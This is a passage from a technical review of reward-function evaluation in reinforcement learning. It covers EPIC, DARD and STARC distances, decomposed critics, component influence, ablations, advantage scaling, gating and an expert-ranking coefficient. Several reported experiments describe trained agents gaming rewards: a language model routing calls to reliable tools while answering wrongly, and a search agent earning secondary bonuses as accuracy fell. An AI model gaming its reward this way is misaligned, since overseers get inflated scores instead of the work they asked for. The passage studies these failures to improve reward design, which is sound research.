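1. Canonicalisation replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average.
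2. Normalisation divides the result by its own size, so that doubling a reward makes no difference.
3. The last step measures the distance between the two results, for example with the L2 distance.

One way to canonicalise uses a fixed reference policy, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for both rewards. With V(s) as the expected return from state s under that policy, the canonical reward is

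c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the next state in the actual environment. Shaping cancels out of this formula. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, V(s) falls by Φ(s) and V(s′) falls by Φ(s′), which removes exactly what the shaping added.

Take the policy that chooses left or right at random as the reference, with γ = 0.5. Under the original reward, left is worth 1 and right 0, so V(A) = 0.5. The canonical rewards are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for left and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for right. Under the shaped reward, V(Y) = −4 and V(A) is again 0.5. Going right gets 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 × (−4) = −0.5, and a step in Y gets −2 + 4 − 2 = 0. The canonical forms are identical:

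| Reward and environment | Left from A | Right from A | Step in X | Step in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, right leads to Y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped, right leads to Y | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, right leads to X | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped, right leads to X | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows show the effect of rerouting the right-hand path to X. Under the shaped reward, V(A) rises to 1.5, and the canonical forms become exact opposites. Each row has a size of about 0.71, so normalisation turns the entries of 0.5 into 0.71. Skalse and Abate use half the L2 distance between normalised rewards, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. By this measure, the distance between the two rewards rises from 0 before the change to the maximum of 1 after it.

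The formula becomes simple for a language model's reward model if the prompt is the state, the response is the action and the episode ends after the response. The canonical score is then the response's score minus the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. This subtraction removes any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt, which comparisons between those responses cannot determine.

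### Three ways to canonicalise

The first measure of this kind was EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its canonical reward is

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)].

A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states drawn independently. The average reward for leaving s contains −Φ(s), so subtracting that average removes −Φ(s) from the shaping. The average for leaving s′ removes Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constants. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ, so it doesn't change the distance.

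EPIC needs no knowledge of how the environment works, because it evaluates the reward for moving from any state to any other, including moves that are currently impossible. In the A, X and Y example, the shaped reward gives 2 for going right wherever that leads. With equal weight on the four moves, the correlation between the EPIC forms is 0 and the distance is 0.71, even though the two rewards are equivalent in the current environment. The distance is therefore misleading for that environment, but it correctly signals that the rewards may not be equivalent in the rerouted one. A reward that followed the shaping formula for every next state would have an EPIC distance of 0 from the original and would remain equivalent to it after the rerouting.

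The trouble is that a learned reward's output for an impossible move may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, which no training data would include. The paper's own measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, 2022), draws the next states from a model of the environment:

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S″) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S′,A,S″)]

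S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. DARD therefore needs a transition model, which may itself be learned, and assumes that the environment won't change much. The last term still pairs S′ with S″, which was chosen to follow s′, so it can include impossible moves. Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD for this. In the small example, the last term includes jumps between X and Y, and the formula turns the shaped reward into 0 for every possible move. Correlation with a constant is undefined, so DARD can't give a distance for this reward.

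STARC measures also depend on the environment, but the reference-policy version doesn't require an explicit model of it. It requires only sampled next states and an estimate of the value function V for a fixed policy, both of which are available wherever reinforcement learning is possible. If the agent will be deployed in a different environment from the one where the reward was learned, the samples should come from the deployment environment.

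### What a small distance guarantees

A distance is useful for validation if it limits how much harm the wrong reward can do. Let R₁ be the intended reward and R₂ the learned one, and suppose that training moves an agent from policy π₁ to policy π₂, which R₂ rates at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

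J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁,R₂).

The left side is the loss, measured by the intended reward. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the formula bounds the loss as a fraction of that gap. The bound holds for any two policies, including those from training that stops early.

A distance is complete if the reverse also holds, meaning that the loss for some pair of policies is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d, where L is a fixed positive constant. Soundness keeps the distance from being small when the two rewards can lead to very different outcomes, and completeness keeps it from being large when they can lead only to similar ones.

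Every STARC measure is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any other measure with both properties is within constant factors of STARC. The constants U and L depend on the environment, so the theorem alone doesn't give the percentage of return lost at a distance of 0.1.

EPIC has a regret bound of its own. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from using the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most

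16K × ‖R₁‖₂ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R₁‖₂ is the overall size of the intended reward's numbers, and K is larger when the optimal policies use transitions that the coverage distribution neglects. But the size of a reward's numbers can be far larger than the difference they make to any policy, and this is how Skalse and colleagues explain their proof that EPIC is not sound.

Two rewards can have a small EPIC distance and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can go left or right, and the floor it reaches is equally likely to be dry or wet either way. Both rewards give 100 for dry and −100 for wet, but the first adds 1 for going left and the second adds 1 for going right. The robot's choice doesn't affect whether the floor is wet, so policies differ only in how often they earn the extra 1. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in opposite orders,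 and their STARC distance is 1. Yet their correlation over the four possible moves is 0.99995, and their EPIC distance is 0.005. With 10,000 in place of 100, the EPIC distance falls to 0.00005, but a robot trained on one reward still gets the lowest possible expected return under the other. No constant U can therefore bound the share of return lost by U times the EPIC distance in every such case.

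EPIC isn't complete either, as the false alarm about the shaped reward suggests. Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure could be complete for all environments. In a world that moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, every policy earns the same, so no reward can cause regret. EPIC is less precise about any one environment because it covers many. In one of their grid worlds, two rewards have the same best policy when the agent's moves always succeed but different ones when the floor is slippery. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27. STARC's guarantee is much tighter but applies to one environment and one discount factor. STARC is therefore the better choice for a robot that will stay in the building where it was trained, but a STARC distance of 0 in the simulator is weak reassurance if nobody knows where the robot will work.

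### What a distance of 0.5 means

EPIC and the halved version of STARC both behave like the angle between two vectors. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree completely, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards (a right angle), and 1 for exact opposites. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, or a correlation of 0.5, so the rewards partly agree. In the results on slightly misspecified IRL, no bound below 0.5 holds. A distance of 0.5 is a large error, though smaller than the distance between unrelated rewards.

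A distance of 0.5 between a learned reward and the intended one doesn't mean that an agent loses half the return, because the loss depends on which options the learned reward misranks. Consider a single choice between A, B and C, which the intended reward scores at 1, 0 and −1. Two learned rewards are each 0.5 away from it. The first scores the options at 1, −1 and 0, which ranks C above B, and the second scores them at 0, 1 and −1, which ranks B above A. An agent that optimises the first still picks A and loses nothing, while an agent that optimises the second picks B and loses 1 out of a possible 2.

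The two learned rewards have the same worst case. The first gives the same value to C and a coin toss between A and B, which the intended reward scores at −1 and 0.5. The second gives the same value to A and a coin toss between B and C, which the intended reward scores at 1 and −0.5. In both cases the agent could lose 1.5, or three quarters of the full range. This worst-case measure may be too strict for a team that cares only about the best policy in a fixed environment, and Skalse and colleagues suggest a weaker definition of regret as future work.

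### How well the distances predict training

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze with a known reward. Rewards learned from numerical labels and from preferences had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward, and policies trained on them did almost as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned by adversarial IRL were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and policies trained on them did badly. The ranking was roughly the same in a second maze, which had the wall in a different place and where none of the rewards had been trained.

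The result depends on which transitions the comparison covers. The researchers also built a reward called Mirage, identical to the true one except for a larger payoff near a false goal behind the wall. A randomly moving agent rarely went there, and an expert almost never did. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was 0.02 on the random agent's transitions and below 0.001 on the expert's, yet a policy trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the worst rewards. Mixing random and expert steps raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert steps took the agent round the wall and the random steps took it off the direct path. Expert demonstrations are often the data a team already has, but in this test they were the worst choice for finding the fault.

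Impossible moves caused the opposite error in the DARD experiments. In a task where an agent avoids bouncing balls, a reward fitted closely to a shaped version of the true one had an EPIC distance of 0.69 and a DARD distance of 0.03, and the policy trained on it did well. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC put a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the truth than one learned from labels, although a policy trained on the first earned 33, compared with 82 for the second. DARD ranked them correctly. However, DARD works poorly when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because it then measures mostly noise. This can happen, for example, when a robot acts many times a second and each action barely changes its distance from the goal.

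Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated worlds with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC measure using the same L2 distance. The experiment counted only the regret of optimal policies, while STARC's bound covers more, and results from such small random worlds may not carry over to robotics. The choice of distance also mattered, and the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052 with a poor choice for the last two steps.

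In large environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from samples, and noise can inflate the estimates. In another robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues measured a STARC distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself. The true distance is 0, and exact opposites are 2 apart. The measured distance was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly. A fixed pass mark would have been useless here, but a team could first measure the distance from its reference reward to a shaped copy and treat that as the zero point.

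### When there is no reference reward

All these experiments compare a learned reward with a true one that was already known. Outside benchmarks, the true reward is rarely available, as Gleave and colleagues acknowledge. Wilde and Alonso-Mora make the same point about robots that learn from people, where a real user's reward is generally unknown and researchers test their algorithms on simulated users instead. The need for a true reward is the main practical limit of reward distances, and a better formula will not remove it. Where experts can rank behaviour but can't write down a reward, their rankings have to serve as the reference.

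Reward distances are still useful for benchmarks. If a benchmark's designers know the true reward, they can test whether a learning method recovers it without training a policy each time. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a carefully built proxy where the true reward is resource-intensive to evaluate or exists only as human judgements. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so if a reward is 0.05 from the proxy and the proxy is at most 0.1 from the true reward, the first reward is at most 0.15 from the true one. For a proxy trained on human data, however, nobody can measure the distance between the proxy and the true reward.

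The distance can also be used to compare a new version of a reward with an old one that people trust. Suppose the delivery robot's designers trust their weights of 10, 1 and 20, and treat the choice between the careful route, the short cut and the depot as a single decision. Lowering the collision weight to 5 gives a distance of 0.58. Lowering it to 13 gives a distance of 0.12, even though the three policies stay in the right order, because the distance also reflects wrong trade-offs between mixtures of them. This check takes seconds and can be run whenever someone retrains or edits the reward.

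A large distance between the old and new versions of a reward shows only that something important changed. If the team retrained the reward to fix a fault, the distance should be large, and someone still has to look at the transitions where the versions disagree and decide which is right. A small distance means that the new version has probably kept both the merits and the faults of the old one. Gleave and colleagues also propose grouping rewards learned by different methods, because a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make independent errors, but methods trained on the same judgements from the same annotators may agree because they share a mistake.

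## How much does each part of a reward shape behaviour?

A reward distance describes a whole reward, so it can't show which component causes an agent's behaviour. The size of each component doesn't reliably show this either. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Pacman with a reward of 1 for each ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill, 20 to 160 for eating a ghost and −10 for dying. The agent concentrated on ordinary pills, which earned the smallest reward each, because the maze contains so many of them. To get an agent that preferred power pills, they cut the weights of all the other components to a hundredth.

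### Splitting the value of an action

If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the value of an action is the same weighted sum of component values:

Q(s,a) = w₁Q₁(s,a) + w₂Q₂(s,a) + …

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the agent's current policy, and Q₁ counts only the first component. The formula holds because a return is a sum over time, so adding up each component over the trajectory and then combining the totals gives the same result as combining the components at every step. The two results remain equal after averaging over possible trajectories.

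The values of the reward's parts must all be computed for the same policy. A delivery robot might make the most progress by crossing town and be safest staying at the depot. It can't do both at once, so the best achievable progress and the best achievable safety don't add up to the best achievable total.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the critic one output for each component. After each step, training moves each output towards

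rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′,a′),

which is the component's reward for that step plus its own discounted estimate for the next one. If a step uses 1 unit of energy and the critic expects the rest of the trip to use 3, then with γ = 0.9 the new target for energy is −1 − 2.7 = −3.7. The actor trains on the weighted sum of the outputs, as it would with an ordinary critic.

Learning a separate value for each reward component is harder than learning one value for the total, and the simplest version of this method did worse than the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. MacGlashan and colleagues made two changes to improve it. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because critics tend to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component makes the total too low, so the new method takes every component from whichever critic has the lower total. The second change keeps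 a component with large errors from dominating the updates to the shared network. With both changes, the method slightly outperformed soft actor-critic overall on eight simulated control tasks, but it was much slower, at 26 training steps per second on one task compared with 174.

### A large component with no influence

Suppose an agent has three actions, and its reward has a task term, a safety term and a survival bonus. These are the component values, with the weights already included:

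| Action | Task | Safety | Survival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | −4 | 50 | 51 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 50 | 53 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The agent picks the second action, which has the highest total, 53 points. The survival bonus supplies 50 of those points, but removing only the bonus leaves totals of 1, 3 and 1, so the agent still picks the second action. Removing only the safety term gives totals of 55, 53 and 50, and the agent picks the first action. Removing only the task term gives totals of 46, 50 and 51, and the agent picks the third.

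The bonus has no influence here because every action earns it. In another state, where one action would make the agent fall over and lose the bonus, it could determine which action the agent chooses. Influence therefore has to be measured in particular states, and an average can hide a component that matters only in rare emergencies.

If the safety term is replaced with two penalties of −3 on the first action, perhaps one for driving close to a pedestrian and one for driving fast near a pedestrian, the totals are 49, 53 and 50, and the agent still chooses the second action. Removing either penalty raises the first action to 52, which isn't enough to change the choice. Removing both raises it to 55, and the agent takes the dangerous action. A team that tested each penalty separately would find that neither affects the choice, and might delete both as unnecessary.

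### Explaining a single decision

The same figures can help explain an agent's decisions to the people who use or supervise it. Septon and colleagues ran two user studies, one with Pacman and one with a simulated motorway, in which participants tried to work out different agents' priorities. Bar charts of the component values helped them more than a selection of important moments from the agents' behaviour. Showing the moments as well helped further when the priorities differed only slightly.

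In the motorway study, participants saw bars for every available action, but in the Pacman study they saw bars only for the chosen one. Bars for a single action can't show how much each part of the reward influenced the choice. In the example above, the chart for the second action would consist almost entirely of the survival bonus. Plotting the difference between two actions would be more informative. Compared with the first action, the second scores 2 points lower on the task, 4 points higher on safety and the same on survival.

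The bars in these charts can also overstate what the agent will collect, because the researchers' training method estimates each component as if the agent would pursue only that component from then on. The critic with several outputs avoids this by estimating every component for the policy the agent actually follows.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains an existing agent without retraining it. A language model rewrites the reward's code to return each component separately, and a simulator then runs the policy forward. This shows the user the size and timing of each component, so they can see when an action lowers the reward now but raises it later. The method requires access to the reward's code and a reasonably accurate simulator.

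### Measuring influence

MacGlashan and colleagues define the influence of component i in state s as the distance between the best action with the component and the best action without it:

Iᵢ(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*₋ᵢ(s)‖

Here π* is the optimal policy for the full reward and π*₋ᵢ is the optimal policy for the reward without component i. The actions are lists of numbers, such as the forces applied to a robot's joints, so the distance between them is easy to calculate.

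Finding π*₋ᵢ would require training a new agent for every component. The first approximation keeps the current agent's value estimates, subtracts component i from the total, and checks which action is now best. The three-action example used this approximation.

Even finding the best action can be slow when actions are continuous. The second approximation therefore compares one small step of improvement with and without the component:

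Iᵢ(s) ≈ λ‖∇Q(s,a) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s,a)‖

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the value rises fastest as the action changes, and how steeply it rises; a is the policy's current action, and λ is the step size. Since the two values differ only by wᵢQᵢ, the formula simplifies to λ|wᵢ|‖∇Qᵢ(s,a)‖, so a component has high influence if its weighted value changes steeply around the current action. Dividing a component's influence by the sum of all components' influences gives its fractional influence.

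For example, suppose a robot chooses a speed v, and its reward is the sum of a progress value, −(v − 4)², and a safety value, −(v − 2)². The best speed is 3. Removing safety raises it to 4 and removing progress lowers it to 2, so each component has an influence of 1. The gradients at a speed of 3 are 2 and −2, which are equal in size, so the components also have equal influence under the approximation.

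The approximation can fail if a component changes abruptly. Suppose the safety value were instead a penalty of 100 for any speed above 3. The best speed would still be 3, and removing the penalty would still raise it to 4, but the penalty is flat at speeds just below 3. The approximation would therefore suggest that safety has no influence on an agent driving at 2.99. A neural network would smooth the edge somewhat and make the problem less severe, but it is still worth removing hard limits to check directly how behaviour changes.

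### Diagnosing Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker

In the Lunar Lander simulation, an agent is rewarded for landing a spacecraft and penalised for crashing and using its engines. Smaller shaping terms reward it for staying upright, slowing down, approaching the landing pad and touching down with both legs. Across ten training runs, MacGlashan and colleagues found that the crash penalty had high influence at first and less later, while the landing reward had almost no influence early on. This suggests that the agent learned to avoid crashing before it learned to land. The terms for position, angle and speed remained influential throughout, so the agent may have relied too much on them. Several other terms never had much influence.

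The separate value estimates also revealed a fault in the agent's observations rather than in the weights. Near the end of an episode, the critic predicted most components well but not the landing reward. An ordinary critic, which predicts only the total, would have shown an error but not which component it came from. The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change in between, so the critic couldn't predict how soon the reward would come. When the researchers added an input showing how long the spacecraft had been still, the correlation between predicted and actual landing returns over the last 25 steps rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.

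In the harder version of Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot earns reward for moving forward over obstacles and loses reward for falling. In one run by a trained agent, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except at the edge of a pit, where the penalty is supposed to matter, and at a point where the robot got stuck and preferred standing still to risking a fall.

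The penalty caused a similar problem early in training. An untrained robot falls much more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty first and stands still to avoid it. Influence measurements supported this explanation: the penalty had more influence at first, and the forward term overtook it as the agent improved. MacGlashan and colleagues then started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it gradually towards 1, which produced significantly more forward movement early in training. The designers presumably meant the penalty to teach the robot to walk safely, but it initially discouraged walking. The standard weights also produce a good walker eventually, so in this case they only slowed learning.

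### Influence, retraining and logging

Researchers can test a component by measuring its one-step influence, by retraining the agent without it (an ablation), or by logging the component's average score during training. These tests answer different questions:

| Test | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-step influence | Would the current agent choose differently without this component? | It ignores how training would have gone without it |
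| Retraining | What agent would training produce without this component? | It requires a training run for each variant, and runs differ by chance |
| Logging | Does the agent score better on this component as it learns? | It doesn't show what caused the change |

A reward term's average influence can disagree with the effect of retraining without it. A trained walker may rarely come close to falling, so the falling penalty could have low average influence even if training without it would produce a robot that often risks falling. Measuring influence also requires estimates of action values, which a critic would provide, but popular training methods for language models don't use one. Most evidence about language models therefore comes from retraining and logs.

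Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, did both. They trained language models to complete tasks by calling software tools, such as a calendar or a banking service. The reward has terms for making valid calls, covering all the required steps in order, avoiding unnecessary calls, choosing the right tools and filling in the right argument values. They retrained one model, Qwen3-4B, without each term in turn and tested it on three benchmarks:

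| Term removed | Weight | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Validity | 0.5 | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Efficiency | 0.15 | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Tool name | 0.2 | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Argument values | 0.1 | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |

The components that improved most during training were not the ones that mattered most. Coverage improved most, while validity levelled off early, yet removing validity lowered scores on BFCL and T-Eval more than removing coverage did. A component can stop improving because the agent has learned it, and still be necessary to keep the agent from unlearning it. The weights were no better a guide to importance. Removing the tool-name term, with a weight of 0.2, lowered the BFCL score more than removing coverage, with a weight of 0.5.

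Removing the argument term raised the BFCL score by 1.6 points and lowered the score on τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, by about 4. Abdelaziz and colleagues suggest that the model makes calls more aggressively without this term, which helps on BFCL and hurts on τ²-bench. The BFCL gain may also be due to chance, because changing only the language model that wrote the training conversations lowered the BFCL score by 6.4 points, more than any removal in the table did. That change moved the τ²-bench score by only 0.4 points, so the τ²-bench loss is better evidence of the term's effect.

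How a reward term is designed can matter more than whether it is included. The efficiency penalty normally allows some extra calls, so a task that needs four has a budget of six. Penalising every extra call reduced the BFCL score to 22.4, below the 25.0 scored with no efficiency penalty.

### When components depend on each other

An ablation measures what a component adds to the components that remain. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, found an extreme example with a language model that had to combine up to six tool calls. Every version of the reward scored the format and the final answer. The researchers then added a check that the calls matched each tool's specification, a check that the calls ran without errors, or both:

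| Checks added | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 66.15 |
| Running without errors | 63.58 |
| Matching the specification | 71.28 |
| Both | 98.57 |

Adding the error check alone reduced accuracy by 2.6 points, but adding it to the specification check increased accuracy by 27.3 points. The error check's effect therefore depends on whether the specification check is also used. If the separate effects of the two checks had added up, accuracy with both would have been about 69%.

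The researchers read samples of the model's output to find out why. With only the error check, the model sent most questions to a few tools that reliably ran, and earned that part of the reward even when its answers were wrong. The specification check made this strategy less rewarding. When the researchers left out a check, they also redistributed its weight among the remaining terms, so the experiment changed the balance of the reward as well as its contents. The reweighting seems unlikely to explain a difference this large, but it could explain smaller effects in similar experiments.

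*FlowDPG* (2026) removed two reward terms, separately and together, in an experiment where a robot had to open a small case, handle the pods inside, close the case and put it down. One term rewarded progress within a stage, and the other was a bonus for completing a stage. Final stage coverage was 80% without the progress reward, 76% without the completion bonus, and 60% without either. With both removed, the reward no longer distinguished a closed case the robot had yet to open from one it had already closed again. The robot often skipped the middle of the task and put the case down immediately.

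Removing a term can also affect measures that seem to belong to other terms, so checking only the removed term's own measure can miss much of the effect. The recommendation system in *ProRL* (2026) has separate reward terms for click-through rate and for two measures called IoI and IoR. On a dataset of books, removing the IoR term lowered IoR from 1,383 to 126, as expected, but it also lowered IoI from 2.98 to 1.15 and click-through rate from 0.86 to 0.76.

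Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten components have 1,024 subsets. A team can still test pairs it has reason to suspect, such as two penalties for similar behaviour, or a pair that includes a check an agent can satisfy without doing the task.

### Ablations that are too small

An ablation that finds no difference may have been unable to detect one. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a reward with terms for correctness, efficiency, reflection and diversity. They tested it on 100 questions by changing the instructions to a language model, without computing a reward or training anything. The full version scored 73%, and versions with one term removed scored 71% or 75%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 8.7 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that no component is individually essential,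 but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of five points.

To estimate a difference between two such scores to within 2 points, a team would need about 3,800 questions for each version, or fewer if it compared both versions on the same questions. More questions don't remove the chance differences between training runs, so the team would need to repeat the training to measure them. *Temporal GRPO* (2026) repeated training for a robot method that compares attempts stage by stage and ignores attempts that never reached the stage in question. Removing the rule that ignores those attempts reduced success from 99.1% to 92.5%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 1.1 points over three runs. The 6.6-point drop is much larger than the variation between runs.

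Unfinished ablations are also easy to over-interpret. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes three incomplete ablations of reward terms for a search agent. One ran out of memory, Verma paused another, and the third had not started. Verma labels the conclusions about these terms as partial or pending.

### How scaling changes a component's weight

In many training methods for language models, the weights in the formula are not the weights that training effectively uses. These methods sample several responses to the same prompt and reward each response relative to the others. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formula for this relative score, called the advantage:

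A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for one response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the group. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any reward that all the responses share, so a component affects training only through how much it varies within the group. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 but varies by only 0.05 between responses, while a style score has a weight of 0.2 and varies by 0.5. Multiplying weight by variation gives 0.05 for correctness and 0.1 for style, so style has twice the effect.

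Dividing by the standard deviation then enlarges the remaining differences. If four responses have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the last one has an advantage of 1.73. If all four are correct and one has slightly better style, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 1.01, and the last one's advantage is again 1.73. The 0.01 difference in style affects training as strongly as the difference between failure and success did. The balance between components can therefore change during training even if nobody edits the weights.

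A large penalty has the opposite effect on the other components. Suppose four valid responses have quality scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.90. The advantages of the best and worst differ by about 2.8. If one of the middle responses is invalid and receives −1 instead, that difference falls to about 0.12, because the invalid response accounts for nearly all the variation. If the invalid response received 0 rather than −1, the difference would be about 0.27.

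A possible remedy is to normalise each component separately before applying the weights. The weights would then correspond more closely to each component's effect, but this would also amplify components whose remaining differences are mostly noise. Logging each component's variation within groups, as well as its average, would at least show which components most affect the updates.

### Gating

When a reward is a plain sum of its components, an agent can make up for a bad score on one with good scores on others. Verma trained a small language model to answer questions with a search engine. The main term was F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely the answer matches the correct one. The reward also added a bonus for basing the answer on the search results and subtracted penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent gained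 more from these secondary terms and the training reward rose to about 0.50, while average accuracy on separate questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma's solution is a gate, which multiplies the secondary terms by a number that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + g(F1) × (secondary terms), where g(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x))

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so a completely wrong answer earns nothing for being well sourced. Verma reports that the gate stopped the agent from gaining reward for well-sourced wrong answers, and that a version without the gate performed worse. Verma acknowledges that the gate doesn't help if the agent almost never gets an answer right, because the secondary terms then have almost no effect.

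The formula also gates the penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer receives no penalty for a hundred pointless searches. If a perfect answer incurred penalties totalling 1.4, its reward would be 1 − 0.73 × 1.4, or about −0.02, and the agent would do slightly better by answering wrongly. Limiting the total penalty, or gating only the bonuses, would avoid that reversal.

A reward gated on correctness is no longer a weighted sum of the original components. Its value can still be split if "well sourced and correct" counts as a single component. But correctness now appears in every term, so ablating it changes the whole reward.

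### Components with unintended effects

A reward component can have a large effect without having the effect its designers wanted. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), a language model learns to rewrite examples that will later be used to train another model. When the reward contained only the task check, 78.25% of the rewrites passed it, compared with 74.96% under the full reward. But models trained on the rewrites from the task-only reward had the lowest average scores, at 39.23 on general tests and 20.07 in mathematics, compared with 43.17 and 21.12 under the full reward.

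Rombach and colleagues trained language models to turn written descriptions into business process diagrams. Their reward combines scores for syntax (following the diagram rules), readability, and match to the description. When they gave syntax three times the weight of each of the other scores, the syntax score of a Llama model fell from 0.926 to 0.662. They conclude that emphasising one score can make the model collapse into a narrow, low-quality style.

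The paper's own results suggest some caution about blaming the weights. Two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward gave Llama syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926. When training started from a Llama model without prior training on diagrams, the same two versions gave 0.839 and 0.664. The 0.664 run also ended with nearly the same readability and matching scores as the syntax-weighted run, so a similar collapse can happen with equal weights. The significance tests compare diagrams from finished models, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

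Rombach and colleagues have stronger evidence about their penalty for invalid diagrams, which received a reward of −1 with the penalty and 0 without it. Without the penalty, a Qwen model produced 104 valid diagrams out of 105, compared with 101 with it, but the syntax score fell from 0.888 to 0.750. The score also fell, from 0.875 to 0.784, when they started from a Qwen model without prior training on diagrams. By comparison, Qwen's scores under the two identical rewards differed by no more than 0.02. Counting valid diagrams alone would have missed the penalty's effect on syntax. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from settling on one template.

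## How is a reward compared with expert judgement?

Influence measurements show how a reward's components affect an agent, but only someone who knows the task can judge whether those effects are right. An expert can also help test a reward by ranking attempts at the task. The reward function ranks the same attempts by their returns, and comparing the two rankings tests the reward without training an agent on it. Unlike EPIC and STARC, this comparison doesn't need a reference reward.

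### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, express this comparison as a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. An expert states preferences between pairs of trajectories, and the reward and its discount factor order the same pairs by return. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

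P is the number of pairs that the expert and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the pairs tied only for the expert. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic for comparing rankings, which ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, so 75% agreement gives 0.5.

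The expert can also rank gambles between trajectories. In an example from the paper, a car can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option has a 90% chance of safe driving and a 10% chance of a crash, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The expert's ranking matches the reward's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

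The fault is visible only because the expert ranked the gamble. With just the three certain outcomes, the coefficient would have been 1. Changing the crash return to −90 makes the gamble and parking equal, which raises the coefficient to 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91, and any heavier penalty raises it to 1. But with a crash return of −91, an option with a 5% risk of crashing still has an expected return of 4.95, which is higher than the return for staying parked. A coefficient of 1 therefore shows agreement only on the options that the expert ranked.

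The coefficient also gives every pair the same weight. If an expert compares 148 pairs and the reward reverses one of them, the coefficient falls from 1 to 0.99, whether the reversed pair involves wasted fuel or an injured pedestrian. Evaluators should therefore examine the reversed pairs as well as the score.

### Which changes leave the coefficient unaltered

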